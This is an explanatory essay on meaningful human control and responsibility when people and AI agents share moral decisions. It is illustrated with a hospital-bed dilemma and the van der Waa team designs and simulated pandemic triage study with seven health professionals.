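# Human control and explanations when people and AI agents make moral decisions together

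## Human control, moral decisions and explanations

Hospitals, fire services and armed forces increasingly use software to help make decisions about people's lives. Philosophers, lawyers, engineers and psychologists study who controls such decisions, who answers for them, and how much the people involved need to understand about the software. In an invented example, two patients on a hospital ward need intensive care and only one bed is free. A woman of 68 has pneumonia and a weak heart. She arrived an hour before the other patient and looks after a disabled husband at home. The other patient, a man of 45, has blood poisoning and is getting worse faster. A program on the ward computer recommends giving him the bed because it estimates that intensive care would raise his chance of survival from 20 to 70 per cent and hers from 35 to 55. The doctor on duty has a few minutes to accept the recommendation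 or overrule it. Wards under pressure face very similar choices.

Here, an agent is a software system or robot that advises on decisions or takes them itself. The doctor and the program form a human-agent team, which is at least one person and one agent working on a shared task with divided roles. The division can range from an agent that only advises to one that takes every decision while a person watches. This team faces a moral decision, meaning one that affects people's welfare, rights or values and that rules alone do not settle. A rule that gives the bed to whoever gains most favours the man, while first come, first served favours the woman. Many people would also give some weight to her husband, even if no triage protocol mentions him. Van der Waa, Verdult and colleagues (2021) point out in *Moral Decision Making in Human-Agent Teams* that a team can follow every written guideline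 and still behave immorally.

Specialists describe the degree of human involvement by a person's position relative to a "loop", the cycle in which a system takes in information, decides and acts. A person is in the loop when nothing happens until she decides. For example, the porter moves the patient only after the doctor clicks. With a person on the loop, the agent assigns the bed itself while the doctor watches and can step in. With everyone out of the loop, the agent assigns the bed and nobody can intervene, although people still built the agent and chose to install it. Wood, writing mainly about military systems, similarly distinguishes people who take part directly from overseers who may intervene. These labels don't describe how much time or information a person has, so a doctor with ten seconds and one line of text is as much in the loop as a doctor with an hour and both files open.

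### Why a person has to answer for the bed

The usual argument for human control has three premises, and a reader can accept one while doubting another.

The first premise is that nobody can hold an artificial agent to account. Van der Waa and colleagues base this on the law, which gives artificial agents no legal position. Steen, van Diggelen and colleagues (2022), in *Meaningful human control of drones*, assume that only people can bear moral responsibility. The philosopher Robert Sparrow (2007) argues for the premise in *Killer Robots*. To hold someone responsible, he says, is to treat them as a proper object of blame or praise, and so of punishment or reward. One could dock a machine's wages, restrain it or send electric shocks through its sensors, but this would be punishment only if the machine suffered, and in a way that would make people feel they had wronged it if it turned out to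 be innocent. Sparrow doubts that any machine will get that far. If one did, he adds, it would defeat its own purpose, because an army that built robots to spare its soldiers would then have to grieve for the robots. If the premise is right, agents may still act, even for reasons of some kind, but deleting the bed program would not settle anything with the woman's family.

The second premise is that someone must be answerable for the decision. Sparrow defends this for killing in war. He argues that an army owes its enemies at least that somebody accepts responsibility for their deaths, and that otherwise it treats them like vermin. Their relatives are entitled to know who was responsible and why they were killed. Courts also cannot prosecute war crimes if nobody can identify the culprit. Much of this also applies to the ward. If the woman dies, her husband can ask why the bed went to another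 patient, and telling him that the system ranked that patient higher does not identify anyone who is responsible.

Not all of Sparrow's argument carries over to intensive care, though, because societies accept some harms for which no one is held responsible. Matthias, in *The responsibility gap* (2004), imagines a technician on Earth who steers a vehicle on Mars through a sandstorm, with radio signals that take twenty minutes to arrive, and loses it in a hole. Nobody blames the technician, and society as a whole bears the loss. Sparrow grants that such accidents happen in war as well, but he objects to weapons whose nature makes it typically impossible to hold anyone responsible. On that reading, the second premise allows for an isolated accident in intensive care, but not for a permanent arrangement in which no one is responsible for any decision about beds.

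The third premise is that nobody can fairly answer for what they could not influence. Matthias says influence involves knowing the particular facts surrounding the action, being able to form a decision freely, and being able to choose from a suitable set of alternatives. Together, the three premises imply that when AI agents share in moral decisions, some person needs enough knowledge and freedom to answer for them fairly. Writing the doctor's name on a form gives her neither, and may only direct blame at whoever was closest to the decision.

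Champagne and Tonkens, in *Bridging the responsibility gap in automated warfare*, try to get around the third premise. They agree with Sparrow that someone must be responsible, and propose that a person of sufficiently high standing could sign a "blank check", accepting responsibility in advance for what an autonomous robot does. A medical director could sign one for the bed program. The proposal has some merit. A person who knowingly settles an important matter by tossing a coin is responsible for doing so, and the director would likewise be responsible for having handed the decision over. But she could not tell the husband why his wife didn't get the bed that night, and her signature alone would not prevent a bad decision.

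### The responsibility gap and the call for "meaningful" control

The third premise causes little trouble with ordinary machines. According to Matthias, control passes to the operator through the operating manual. The maker specifies what the device will do, and an operator who uses it accordingly accepts responsibility for the results. If the device departs from the specification, responsibility returns to the maker. For example, the person who lights a candle is responsible if it burns down a house, but the manufacturer is responsible if it explodes. A learning machine does not fit this division because its behaviour keeps changing after it leaves the factory, in response to experience its maker never saw. Matthias used the term "responsibility gap" for the growing class of machine actions where traditional ways of assigning responsibility clash with people's sense of justice, because nobody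 has enough control to take on the responsibility.

One of Matthias's examples is a learning system of that period that looked for lung cancer in images of biopsies. Its developers built it to avoid missing a cancer, even though this meant more false alarms. It could therefore diagnose cancer in a healthy patient even though the developers had done their best and everyone knew its limits. Matthias rejects having an expert check each diagnosis as a remedy, because the system was meant for places with no experienced pathologist and would be unnecessary if one were there. A ward that takes on an agent because its doctors are short of time has a milder version of this problem, since checking the agent takes time.

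Sparrow argues that autonomous weapons create a responsibility gap. The more autonomous the weapon, the less its programmers can predict or control what it does, so blaming them becomes like blaming parents for what their grown children do. The officer who launches the weapon does not control its choices either. Sparrow compares the situation with that of child soldiers, who act too independently for their commanders to fully control them but are too young to bear the blame themselves. He also expects the requirement for human approval to weaken, because combat speeds up, radio links fail, and a force that waits for a person to approve will lose to one that does not.

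On his account, the problem remains even when a human still approves the decision. A fighter pilot may make the final decision on whether to fire while relying on icons that an AI has computed to mark friend and foe. If the icons are wrong, it is unclear how far the pilot is responsible. A doctor who acts on the 70 per cent figure depends on the agent in much the same way.

Some philosophers deny that responsibility gaps exist, and others accept that they exist but doubt that they matter in themselves. They disagree partly about who is missing when there is a gap. It could be someone to blame, someone who can explain the decision to the affected family, an official who can defend it in public, or someone who sees it as their job to prevent another bad decision.

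*Killer Robots* (2013), a policy paper from Article 36, a British organisation that works to prevent harm from weapons, examines a mismatch in British government policy. In March 2013 a minister promised that weapons would always remain under human control, but a 2011 Ministry of Defence doctrine note had stated that an unmanned aircraft firing on the basis of its own sensors could be entirely legal, provided that the system assessed the legal principles properly. Somebody always sets some of a mission's parameters, so a promise of human control rules out very little. Article 36 instead asked for meaningful human control over individual attacks, with three requirements. Operators and planners must have adequate information about the target area, the mission, the weapon's effects and why the system suggested a particular object as a target. A person must start the attack by a positive action.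 The people who assess the information and carry out the attack must be accountable for what happens. Article 36 (2015) later wrote that, at a minimum, control has to be more than a person "pressing a button when instructed by a computer".

The phrase "meaningful human control" spread faster than agreement on what it means, and in 2021 van der Waa and colleagues could still find no commonly accepted definition. UNIDIR, the United Nations' institute for disarmament research, noticed that people were dropping the words "over individual attacks", which left it unclear whether they meant control over weapons in general, over their critical functions or over each attack. A hospital would likewise have to decide whether it meant control over who gets tonight's bed, over the ranking software or over the admission policy. *On Meaningful Human Control in High-Stakes Machine-Human Partnerships*, by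 McCoy, Burkell and colleagues, takes the term to require involvement that is more than superficial or perfunctory, which is right but not specific enough to test a design against. NATO's Science and Technology Organization released a further report on the subject in January 2026, according to GovConExec, and Nordic Defence Sector says the report finds broad consensus that meaningful human control is necessary.

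### Tracking and tracing

The most influential attempt to define meaningful human control comes from two philosophers in Delft, Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018). *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* builds on John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza's theory of moral responsibility. On that theory, a person controls an action if the mechanism that leads to it responds to reasons and is the person's own. A man with agoraphobia who sees someone in the street in need of help fails the first condition if he agrees that he ought to go out but cannot, because his mechanism doesn't respond to a reason he recognises. Someone who acts under brainwashing fails the second, because the reasons the mechanism responds to are somebody else's. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven treat machines as part of the mechanism through which people act, and apply both conditions to the whole.

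Their first necessary condition is tracking. The system has to be "responsive to the human moral reasons relevant in the circumstances", and people must be able to show and check that it is, however many models, programs or devices stand between a person and the final effects. They take the idea from Robert Nozick's theory of knowledge. In that theory, a true belief is knowledge only if the person would not have held it had it been false. Tracking therefore depends on what the system would have done if things had been different, and the system has to track the facts as well as people's moral reasons.

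Suppose the agent on the ward learned from old files in which patients admitted at night were sicker than average, and now lowers the score of anyone admitted at night. It may rank tonight's two patients correctly and still fail the condition with respect to the facts. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven give the example of an image classifier that seemed to tell wolves from huskies but actually detected snow in the background, so it would have labelled a husky in the snow a wolf.

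Suppose the man has told a nurse that he does not want a ventilator or any other intensive treatment. The bed should then go to the woman, whatever the survival estimates are. If the agent has no field for patients' wishes, its recommendation stays the same. The team may still track the relevant reasons, because the system that has to track them includes the people and the interface as well as the program. The decision will reflect his refusal if a doctor hears about it and overrules the agent, but not if the doctor clicks "accept" out of habit.

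The reasons can come from designers, lawmakers or hospital managers instead of the doctor, as long as they are human reasons. A system under meaningful human control can still do wrong. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe a commander who uses a weapon for an unlawful attack, knowing that it cannot respect the laws of war. In their view, the weapon meets both conditions and she is clearly guilty. A manager who set the bed agent to prefer wealthy patients would also be in control in this sense. Their account also implies that a hospital could improve control without changing the agent. They suggest separate lanes for automated cars that cannot cope with cyclists. Similarly, a second bed or an agreement to transfer patients to a neighbouring hospital would remove a choice that the agent handles badly.

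The second necessary condition is tracing. The system's actions must be traceable to the proper moral understanding of at least one person who designs the system or interacts with it. That person must understand, or be in a position to understand, what the system can do, what its use may cause, and that other people may have "legitimate moral reactions" toward them because of the system's effects and their own role. The name comes from cases like drunk driving, where the driver has lost control by the time of the crash but is responsible because of an earlier decision to drink.

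One person has to satisfy both parts at the same time, and the bed example can fail this requirement even if no one means harm. Suppose the developers know that the agent learned almost entirely from patients under 60, and assume that doctors will allow for it. The doctor knows that the decision is hers and that the family will look to her, but she assumes that the estimate for a woman of 68 is as good as the one for a man of 45. The developers and the doctor each meet only one part of the tracing requirement. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe the same split between programmers and military commanders and count it as a responsibility gap. They propose training, and they also say that users should check beforehand whether a system will let them do what they ought to do, and that designers should make that check feasible.

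Tracing can reach back to an earlier moment, which raises the question of whether anyone needs to approve each decision. Peter Asaro, a critic of autonomous weapons, insists that an operator must decide on each attack close to the time it happens. Roorda, who writes on the law of targeting, holds that a commander who has followed NATO's targeting procedures already has enough control. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven agree with Roorda that control does not have to be close in time or place. But they do not think current procedures are enough, because a procedure can require commanders to understand a weapon without ensuring that they do. By the same logic, a committee that set the agent's priorities in spring could be in control of how a bed is allocated in October, if its members understood what they were approving.

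A harder problem is that "reasons" can mean two things. A motivating reason is the combination of a belief and a desire that someone acts on. A normative reason is a fact that counts in favour of acting, whether or not anyone has noticed it. The two differ when people make mistakes. For example, the doctor might favour the man because she believes that the woman has advanced dementia, when she actually read this in another patient's file. She would have a motivating reason, but not the normative reason she thinks she has. An agent will go along with her error if it responds to the reasons she has rather than the reasons she ought to have.

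Writers who turned tracking into guidance for engineers have mostly referred to intentions, plans and goals, and so treat reasons as motives. The objection is that the underlying theory of responsibility requires normative reasons instead. A drug addict acts on very strong motives, but such theories excuse him because he has lost the ability to act on the good reasons he has to stop. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's own text is ambiguous. Their definition refers to relevant moral reasons, which sounds normative, but the guilty commander's weapon meets the tracking condition because it follows the reasons she happens to have.

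The normative reading has its own problem, because on many moral theories, including classical utilitarianism, a reason for one person is a reason for everyone. If the man's larger gain in survival is a reason to give him the bed, it is a reason for the doctor, the developer and the medical director alike. An agent that responds to that fact is not responding to the doctor's reasons in particular, so tracking cannot show who is in control or who should answer for the decision.

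One solution is to reject those moral theories. Another is to go back to motives and give up the support of the theory of responsibility. The option that gives up the least is to use tracing alone to decide who is responsible, and to keep tracking as a test of whether the system responds to what matters. The 2018 account mostly allows this, because its definition of tracking requires only that the reasons be human and doesn't specify whose they are. A hospital would then make two separate checks, one on what the agent weighs and one on who can answer to the husband, and a good result on one could not make up for a bad result on the other.

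Neither condition includes a time requirement. Van der Waa and colleagues adopt one from a NATO research group, HFM-ET-178, which requires that people be able to make informed choices in sufficient time to influence an AI-based system and bring about a wanted effect or prevent an unwanted one, now or later. To make an informed choice, a person must understand the situation and the system well enough to predict what the system will do and what will result. Sufficient time may be seconds at the bedside or months while a hospital configures the agent. A doctor may meet only one of these requirements, for example if she has both files open but only thirty seconds left, which is too little time to use them. Van der Waa and colleagues also accept that a person need not be in the loop all the time, and they treat control as something that researchers can measure.

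### What explanations are supposed to add

Each of these accounts depends on somebody understanding the system. Tracing requires a person who understands what it can do, the NATO group calls for an informed choice, and Article 36 wanted operators to know why an object had been identified as a target. Van der Waa and colleagues argue that people need an accurate and current mental model of the agent to stay in control, covering what it observes and how it reaches decisions from those observations. Without explanations from the agent, they argue, people will lack this model and so cannot exercise control accurately and in time. Matthias's paper gives the technical reason why these explanations have to be added separately. Older expert systems stored their knowledge as explicit rules that a person could inspect and correct, but a neural network stores it in the strengths of its connections,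 so an observer can only feed it test cases and see what comes out.

Control plainly requires understanding, but it is less clear that explanations provide it. An explanation would have to reflect accurately how the agent reached its output, and the doctor would have to read it. Van der Waa and colleagues themselves list the risk that people under time pressure will ignore explanations. The doctor might also come to understand the agent without explanations, through training or months of seeing where it goes wrong. Only experiments can show how much explanations add. They also have to compare types of explanation, because the types differ a good deal in what they would tell her about the same two patients.

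A confidence explanation shows her how sure the agent is. For the man, it might read: "Admit. In 43 of 50 similar past cases this recommendation was correct." A longer version would show her those past cases, but it would take more time and attention to read. The word "correct" is a problem in a moral decision because there is no record of who should have had the bed, whereas a survival estimate can be checked against what happened. The count may therefore only show how often the agent agreed with earlier doctors. If those doctors tended to pass over older patients, an agent that does the same will score well.

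Feature attribution shows which facts weighed most in the agent's output: "For admission: falling blood pressure (strong), age 45 (moderate), healthy heart (moderate). Against: arrived later (weak)." Designers can turn this into a bar chart that a doctor can read at a glance, and van der Waa and colleagues think feature attribution is useful for spotting biases that need correction. But a doctor who sees age on the list still doesn't know why it is there. The agent may be using age to estimate the chance of survival, or it may be favouring younger patients simply because they are young, which her hospital may well forbid. Users also tend to interpret the same attribution differently, and van der Waa and colleagues cite studies in which attributions were unreliable, misleading or manipulated.

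A contrastive explanation says why the agent chose one option rather than a specific alternative. In this case, the agent might say, "I chose the man rather than the woman because intensive care adds 50 percentage points to his chance of survival and 20 to hers." This is close to what people usually want when they ask why, and the contrast limits the answer to a few reasons. But the agent has to know which alternative the questioner has in mind. In 2021, van der Waa and colleagues judged that agents could not infer this from an open question in a complex moral task. They thought contrastive explanations could be useful where there are only two options, where the contrast never changes, or where people have time to state it. A choice between two patients for one bed meets the first condition, but only until the doctor also considers moving the woman to another hospital.

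A consequence explanation lists the possible good and bad results of each option. "Admit the man: 70 per cent chance that he survives, 35 per cent that she does. Admit the woman: 55 per cent for her, 20 per cent for him." On average, 1.05 patients survive if the man is admitted and 0.75 if the woman is. Steen and colleagues sketch a similar support system for soldiers who operate a surveillance drone. It sets out the pluses and minuses of possible actions and leaves the judgement to the operator. They see two difficulties with it. Some values, such as the safety of one's own troops and the goodwill of local people, have no common measure, and someone has to choose which outcomes to include. The bed agent's list, for example, leaves out the husband. The list also contains much about the patients but hardly anything about the agent, so it could help the doctor to decide well without helping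 her learn when to distrust the agent.

Any of these texts might win the doctor's trust without improving her understanding, which can lead to overreliance and automation bias. Overreliance is following an agent when it is wrong. Automation bias is the tendency to give a machine's output more weight than the evidence warrants. Suppose the man's low blood pressure reading comes from a faulty cuff, and the doctor's paper chart shows a normal, more reliable reading from the same minute. She sees both, believes the screen and admits the man, who actually needed the bed less than the woman did. The extra weight she gave the screen is automation bias, and admitting him on the agent's advice is overreliance. A doctor can have automation bias without overrelying on an agent if the agent is always right.

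This can happen even when the agent only advises. The agent may bias people without their knowing it, which van der Waa and colleagues list as a drawback of this arrangement. According to Steen and colleagues, very little meaningful human control remains if a support system leads its operators to always follow it or always disregard it. Overreliance is easy to identify in the case of the faulty cuff, because the agent is wrong about a fact. It is much harder to establish when the files are accurate and the disagreement is over whether the man's larger gain outweighs an earlier arrival and a dependent husband, because nobody can call the agent wrong without first taking a side.

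## Three ways to share moral decisions with an agent

In the bed example, the doctor takes advice from the program and decides for herself. The hospital could also let the program handle ordinary admissions and call her for the hard ones, or let it assign every bed according to priorities she stated beforehand. Each of these is a team design, a set of fixed rules for who decides, who advises, who may overrule and who explains what.

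Van der Waa, van Diggelen and colleagues (2020), in *Allocation of Moral Decision-Making in Human-Agent Teams*, studied team designs because they doubted that anyone would soon, if ever, build an agent fit to make moral decisions alone. An agent with a partial understanding of morality can still help. For example, it might judge a situation's moral sensitivity (how morally weighty it is) and leave the decision to a person. In 2021, van der Waa and colleagues developed three designs for a hospital in a pandemic: decision support, dynamic task allocation and supervised autonomy. The agent does more by itself in each successive design, so it needs more knowledge of human values.

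### Decision support

In decision support, the doctor makes every decision, so nobody has to sort the morally sensitive cases from the others. The agent has learned from how other doctors treated earlier patients. It shows her the estimated chance of survival for each level of care and recommends one level. She has nothing to overrule, because the recommendation has no effect until she acts.

The agent gives its advice with a confidence explanation and a feature attribution, to help the person decide whether to trust it. If she is about to choose something else, the agent adds a contrastive explanation of why it did not recommend her choice. The timing is sensible because the agent now knows which alternative to compare with its recommendation. But it also means she has more text to read if she disagrees, whereas agreeing takes one click.

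The agent needs no explicit model of moral values for this, but it still passes on the values of the doctors it learned from. Van der Waa and colleagues count this as a strength. They predicted that users would feel in complete control and supported by the people who had taught the agent. A doctor who sees the recommendation as the view of her profession may also defer to it for reasons unrelated to the patients she is treating.

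Besides this hidden influence and the risk that busy doctors skip the explanations, the main predicted drawback was that the agent saves no work, because the doctor still has to decide about every patient and now has to read advice as well. The design is also unsuitable when decisions are needed faster than a person can make them.

### Dynamic task allocation

Dynamic task allocation begins before the shift with value elicitation, which means asking a person about their moral priorities so that these can be built into the agent. During the shift, the agent judges how morally sensitive each decision is, keeps the less sensitive ones and hands the others to the doctor. If two patients need intensive care and only one bed is free, the agent hands both to her and continues placing everyone else. A third patient who needs intensive care during the shortage also goes to her. She can take a patient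 back from the agent or give it one of hers at any time.

She therefore needs to understand why the agent divided the patients as it did and what it intends to do with its own patients. Van der Waa and colleagues recommend a contrastive explanation for the division, because morally sensitive cases contrast clearly with ordinary ones. It might read: "This patient is yours because two people need the last bed. With two beds free, I would have placed both." The agent's intended decisions have no such fixed alternative, so for these they recommend a feature attribution, which the doctor can request.

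The agent has to recognise moral decisions that it can't make itself. For instance, it might know that a choice could lead to someone's death, but not how to choose whose. The 2021 paper argues that this takes a less sophisticated model of values than deciding would. That seems right for a shortage of beds, because an agent can count beds. It is less obvious for the man who refused a ventilator, if there are plenty of beds that night. If the agent doesn't know about his refusal, it treats his case as routine and the doctor never gets to decide.

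The predicted benefits were less work, more time for difficult patients and a sense of working with the agent while keeping control of morally important decisions. The drawbacks were that the doctor no longer makes every decision and needs time to check the division and read the explanations. Van der Waa and colleagues noted that a doctor might feel in control because she can change the division, yet lack the time to do it well. The team could then break the guidelines or go against her values.

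### Supervised autonomy

In supervised autonomy, the agent judges how morally sensitive each situation is and makes all the decisions, using values that the doctor stated beforehand. She watches and can ask why it did something. She cannot stop a decision she dislikes, but she can use what she has learned to change the agent's values at the next elicitation.

The design is for work where people are too slow, as in missile defence, or where communication is too unreliable, as in underground search and rescue. In a hospital, it keeps patients from getting worse while they wait for a doctor to decide. The explanations have to be short, and van der Waa and colleagues again choose feature attribution, which can list both the medical facts and the moral values that counted in a decision. The explanations are most useful later, when the doctor tries to work out which of her stated values to revise.

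This agent needs a model of values detailed enough to settle a dilemma. Since nobody corrects individual decisions, the model's accuracy determines whether the team behaves morally. The predicted advantages were speed and the chance to improve the agent over repeated rounds, but people were expected to feel uncomfortable as supervisors and to be unable to follow everything a fast agent did. They might not feel in control even with a good model, because the effects of a new round of elicitation are hard to see.

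The word "supervised" overstates the person's role, because someone who can watch but not step in is out of the loop for the whole shift. Any control she has comes from her earlier answers, just as the committee's control comes from having approved the agent's priorities in spring.

### Further designs from 2020

The 2020 paper describes four designs, none of which matches the 2021 version of decision support. In all four, the agent does the routine work itself. The designs differ in whether and how a moral decision reaches a person. Van der Waa and colleagues illustrate them with surveillance drones and surgical robots.

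In the arrangement called "human moral decision maker", a person watches the agent's work, notices when a morally sensitive situation is coming up and stops the agent in time to make the decision herself. The agent needs no knowledge of morality, but the person may have too much to watch, or so little that she becomes drowsy. If she misses a moral decision, the agent makes it without anyone intending it to. The paper warns that she could become an "ethical scapegoat".

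"Supported moral decision-making" gives the person less to do. She only has to notice when a situation is morally sensitive, and when she interrupts, the agent tells her what she needs to know. Suppose a surgeon interrupts a robot to deal with a complication. The robot reminds him that the patient had made a decision about quality of life, and that the obvious remedy would conflict with it. The surgeon can then weigh the patient's wishes instead of acting on instinct, though the reminder might also bias him.

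"Coactive moral decision-making" is the design closest to dynamic task allocation. The person does other work until the agent calls her. It then brings her up to date, explains what is morally at stake and helps her decide, for example by ruling out some options. She doesn't have to watch anything, but the handover may take longer than the situation allows, and she depends on the agent for almost everything except the final choice. Unlike in dynamic task allocation, she also cannot intervene in the agent's other work.

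"Autonomous moral decision-making" resembles supervised autonomy, but no person supervises the agent. In 2020, van der Waa and colleagues thought it could not be implemented effectively with the technology of the time, and that human values might be impossible to elicit adequately. The 2021 version adds a human supervisor but depends just as heavily on eliciting values.

### A pandemic ward on a screen

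To compare their three designs, van der Waa and colleagues built a computer simulation of triage, the sorting of patients by the care they will receive. One person and one agent run admissions at an emergency hospital during a pandemic. Each invented patient has an age, a profession, a marital status, a fitness level, and mild, average or severe symptoms. The team sends the patient to intensive care for maximum care, to the ward for moderate care, or home, which in the simulation means no care.

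A simple linear formula determines whether patients recover or deteriorate, based on their symptoms, their fitness and the care they get. They change much faster than real patients would. Patients still waiting receive no care and get worse, so a user who thinks for a long time about one patient harms the others. The speed of a decision therefore matters morally, as well as its content.

The researchers arranged the order of arrival so that dilemmas would occur, mostly over the last bed in intensive care or on the ward. *Measuring meaningful human control in human–AI teaming* (Van den Bosch, Van Diggelen and colleagues, 2025) used a version with three intensive-care beds and six ward beds for each series of sixteen patients. Its users had a simplified copy of the Dutch guidelines for a hospital that can no longer treat everyone normally. These guidelines give a health worker infected on duty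 a stronger claim than a similar patient with another job. Guidelines of this kind soon leave cases undecided. If they favour both young patients and fit ones, for example, they don't settle whether an unfit young patient should come before a fit old one. Users had to decide such cases using their own values.

The agents in the 2021 simulation were much simpler than the designs they represented. For the decision-support agent, the researchers asked ten people without medical expertise what care each of sixteen patients should get if beds were unlimited. The agent recommended the most popular answer if a bed was available, and the next most popular if not. The researchers wrote its explanations beforehand, and its feature attributions listed the five patient characteristics that these ten people had mentioned most. Its advice therefore reflected what laypeople thought each patient needed,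 not anyone's view of who should go without a bed.

The agents for dynamic task allocation and supervised autonomy used the same scoring rule, which van der Waa and colleagues built from the user's answers to a short questionnaire. For each of age, profession, gender and family situation, the user could prioritise one group, such as people under 60, or the opposite group, or neither.

### From four answers to a bed

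A patient's score starts at 3 points for severe symptoms, 2 for average and 1 for mild. Each preference the user has stated adds 0.25 if the patient belongs to the favoured group and subtracts 0.25 otherwise. An answer of "No priority" changes nothing. Together, the four answers can raise or lower a score by at most one point. A patient with at least 2.5 points goes to intensive care, one with at least 1.5 goes to the ward, and anyone below 1.5 goes home.

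A user might favour people under 60, medical staff and parents, and give no priority to either gender. The agent then has to place a 45-year-old nurse with children and average symptoms, and a severely ill 70-year-old who has no children and never worked in medicine.

| | Nurse, 45 | Patient, 70 |
|---|---|---|
| Symptoms | 2 | 3 |
| Under 60 | +0.25 | −0.25 |
| Medical profession | +0.25 | −0.25 |
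| Gender | 0 | 0 |
| Has children | +0.25 | −0.25 |
| Total | 2.75 | 2.25 |
| Care | Intensive care | Ward |

The nurse gets intensive care and the sicker patient doesn't. The agent has followed the user's answers exactly, but many people who gave those answers would be dismayed. They may have meant only that a nurse should come first when two patients are equally ill, but the rule gives the nurse points that can outweigh how ill the other patient is.

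The researchers set the thresholds, and they gave each preference a value of 0.25 without asking the user how much it should count. The effects of these numbers are hard to guess. A single preference can never change the level of care a patient's score calls for, because 0.25 is too small to move any score across a threshold. Two preferences can move patients up a level but not down, while three can do either. If the user had said "no priority" about children, both patients would have scored 2.5 and qualified for intensive care. Her answer to that question moved the 70-year-old down to the ward, though she had probably never considered whether having children should outweigh being severely ill.

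Under the rule, a one-year difference in age can also change where a patient is treated. A severely ill 59-year-old with no children and no medical job scores 2.75 and qualifies for intensive care, but the score drops to 2.25 when the patient turns 60. The published formula also has no term for the number of free beds, so the 70-year-old would go to the ward even if intensive care were empty, although most people who state a priority have a shortage in mind.

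Dynamic task allocation might not catch any of this. Its agent handed two patients to the user if they had the same score and only one bed was left. The nurse and the 70-year-old have different scores, so the agent could treat both as ordinary cases, and the user would have to notice the problem and take the patients back. Under supervised autonomy she could not take them back, and even when two patients tied, the bed went to whichever came first.

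Van den Bosch and colleagues later revised the rule. They added fitness, divided the sum of the preference points by five, and raised the thresholds to 3 for intensive care and 2 for the ward. Assuming average fitness, the nurse now scores 2.4 and the 70-year-old 2.5, so the same answers put both on the ward. The revised agent for dynamic task allocation also handed over patients whose scores were within half a point of each other, a clear improvement that would bring these two to the user's attention.

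The revised rule treats age more oddly. If a user said that age should not count, the agent used the age scale in the guidelines, which gives points to the young and takes them from the old. A user who wanted to favour people under 60 got a scale with the same numbers, so the two answers had the same effect on every patient. One could defend this because doctors have to follow guidelines whether or not they agree with them. But a user who had said that age should not count would be surprised to see a severely ill 70-year-old of average fitness, with a score of 2.9, miss out on intensive care because of age.

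### Rejecting the result of one's own answers

A user who objects to the decision about the nurse's bed might be objecting because the rule didn't capture what she meant. But the translation could also be fair, and the case may have shown her that she doesn't believe what she said. Favouring parents sounds reasonable in a questionnaire, but less so when it means a severely ill person doesn't get a bed. Repeating the elicitation could deal with either problem, provided she can tell which one she has. A feature attribution would show her that parenthood counted, but not that it counted exactly as much as age or that it changed the decision. One of the health professionals who tried the 2021 designs understood the agent's reasoning but did not always agree with its decisions.

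Part of the difficulty is that she had to answer before she had seen the patients. *Team Design Patterns for Meaningful Human Control in Responsible Military Artificial Intelligence* (Van Diggelen, Boshuijzen-van Burken and Abbass, 2025) argues that instructing a machine in advance requires "anticipatory awareness", the ability to imagine the morally important features of future situations. In the paper's example, someone sends a drone to photograph a village along a route that avoids sacred buildings. The drone comes across a funeral procession, for which it has no instructions, and the person may have lost control without knowing it. The paper also describes the Harpy, a weapon that searches for an enemy radar for up to two hours after launch, so its user has to foresee only what could happen in that time.

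The triage questionnaire requires a different kind of foresight. The first scoring rule distinguishes 24 kinds of patient, based on three stated preferences and three levels of symptoms. To know what she was approving, the user would have had to picture all of them, including severely ill patients with none of the traits she favours.

She may also not have thought very hard. Van den Bosch and colleagues concluded in hindsight that just asking people how they value a social characteristic does not make them reflect deeply enough, and suggested exploring their beliefs in a dialogue. Another option is to show people pairs of patients and infer their values from their choices. Those choices would concern specific cases rather than general statements, but the method assumes that people have settled preferences. *On The Stability of Moral Preferences* (2024) tested this assumption by repeating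 comparisons between patients who needed a kidney, with the patients and their features in a different order. It found that the answers were unstable and warned that AI tools built on them might not match people's values. *Can AI Model the Complexities of Human Moral Decision-Making?* (2025), an interview study about kidney allocation, also questions whether the standard methods suit moral preferences.

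A recent alternative is to ask people about a policy's overall results instead of individual patients. In *Preference Elicitation for Policy Optimization and Application to Aligning Heart Transplantation* (2026), people compared the outcomes of different ways to allocate donor hearts, and about 40 comparisons were enough to model their preferences accurately. A computer then searched for an allocation policy that fit those preferences. Measured by them, the policy achieved 95 per cent of the best result possible with hindsight, compared with 66 per cent for current American policy. This approach avoids the worst problem with the triage questionnaire, since people judge what a policy does overall before anyone adopts it. They may still be shocked by an individual case, because someone can prefer a policy's overall results and still think that a particular heart went to the wrong patient.

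## Health professionals triaging patients with an agent

In November 2020, van der Waa and colleagues had seven health professionals in the Netherlands run the simulated pandemic hospital, first alone and then under each of the three team designs. The researchers wanted to know whether people who do this kind of work would feel in control of the team's decisions and whether the agent's explanations would help. Four of the seven had done triage as volunteers, for example with the Red Cross. The other three worked in hospitals and had more experience with intelligent machines.

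Each participant spent about two hours with an experimenter. After reading the scenario and the guidelines, they triaged 16 patients alone. They then triaged 16 patients in each of three rounds with an agent, always in the order decision support, dynamic task allocation and supervised autonomy. They thought aloud as they worked, and could depart from the guidelines if these seemed inappropriate. After each round with an agent, they rated statements such as "I felt responsible for the well-being of patients" from 1 to 5, and the experimenter used their answers as prompts for an open interview. Van der Waa and colleagues did not intend the questionnaires to be used as measurements on their own.

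After the solo round, participants also rated the simulation's realism from 0 to 100. They gave an average of 75.7 for how well it matched their own idea of triage and 76.4 for how well its pressures matched what they would expect in reality, although two of them thought patients arrived too fast. The participants had not yet encountered any of the agents, so these scores apply only to the simulated hospital.

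Interviewing seven people recruited through personal and professional networks can reveal how a design goes wrong, but not how often. If four of the seven report a problem, the true share among similar professionals could be between about 18 and 90 per cent, even if the sample were random. Van den Bosch and colleagues later turned the task into a quantitative experiment.

### Advice from "all those other doctors"

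Participants found triage with decision support difficult and strenuous, but felt sufficiently in control. They felt responsible for giving every patient the best possible care and knew patients got worse while they deliberated. Most said they could cope with this, partly because the agent showed them the chance of survival for each level of care. All seven thought their decisions had followed the guidelines and their own values.

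If the agent agreed with the health professionals' first opinion, they took this as confirmation. If it disagreed, many of them changed their decision. They generally assumed that the advice represented what doctors would decide, and one said that "all those other doctors probably know best". In fact, the advice came from laypeople who had not had to think about scarcity, so health professionals who changed their decision to match it were giving up their own judgement about scarce beds.

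Van der Waa and colleagues did not report how often a change of mind made a decision worse, and some changes may have been improvements, so the interviews do not establish overreliance. It is also unclear whether correcting the misunderstanding would have helped. In the experiments in *Do as AI say*, physicians often failed to dismiss inaccurate diagnostic advice, whether it supposedly came from an AI or from another person. Those with less expertise in the task were especially likely to agree with it.

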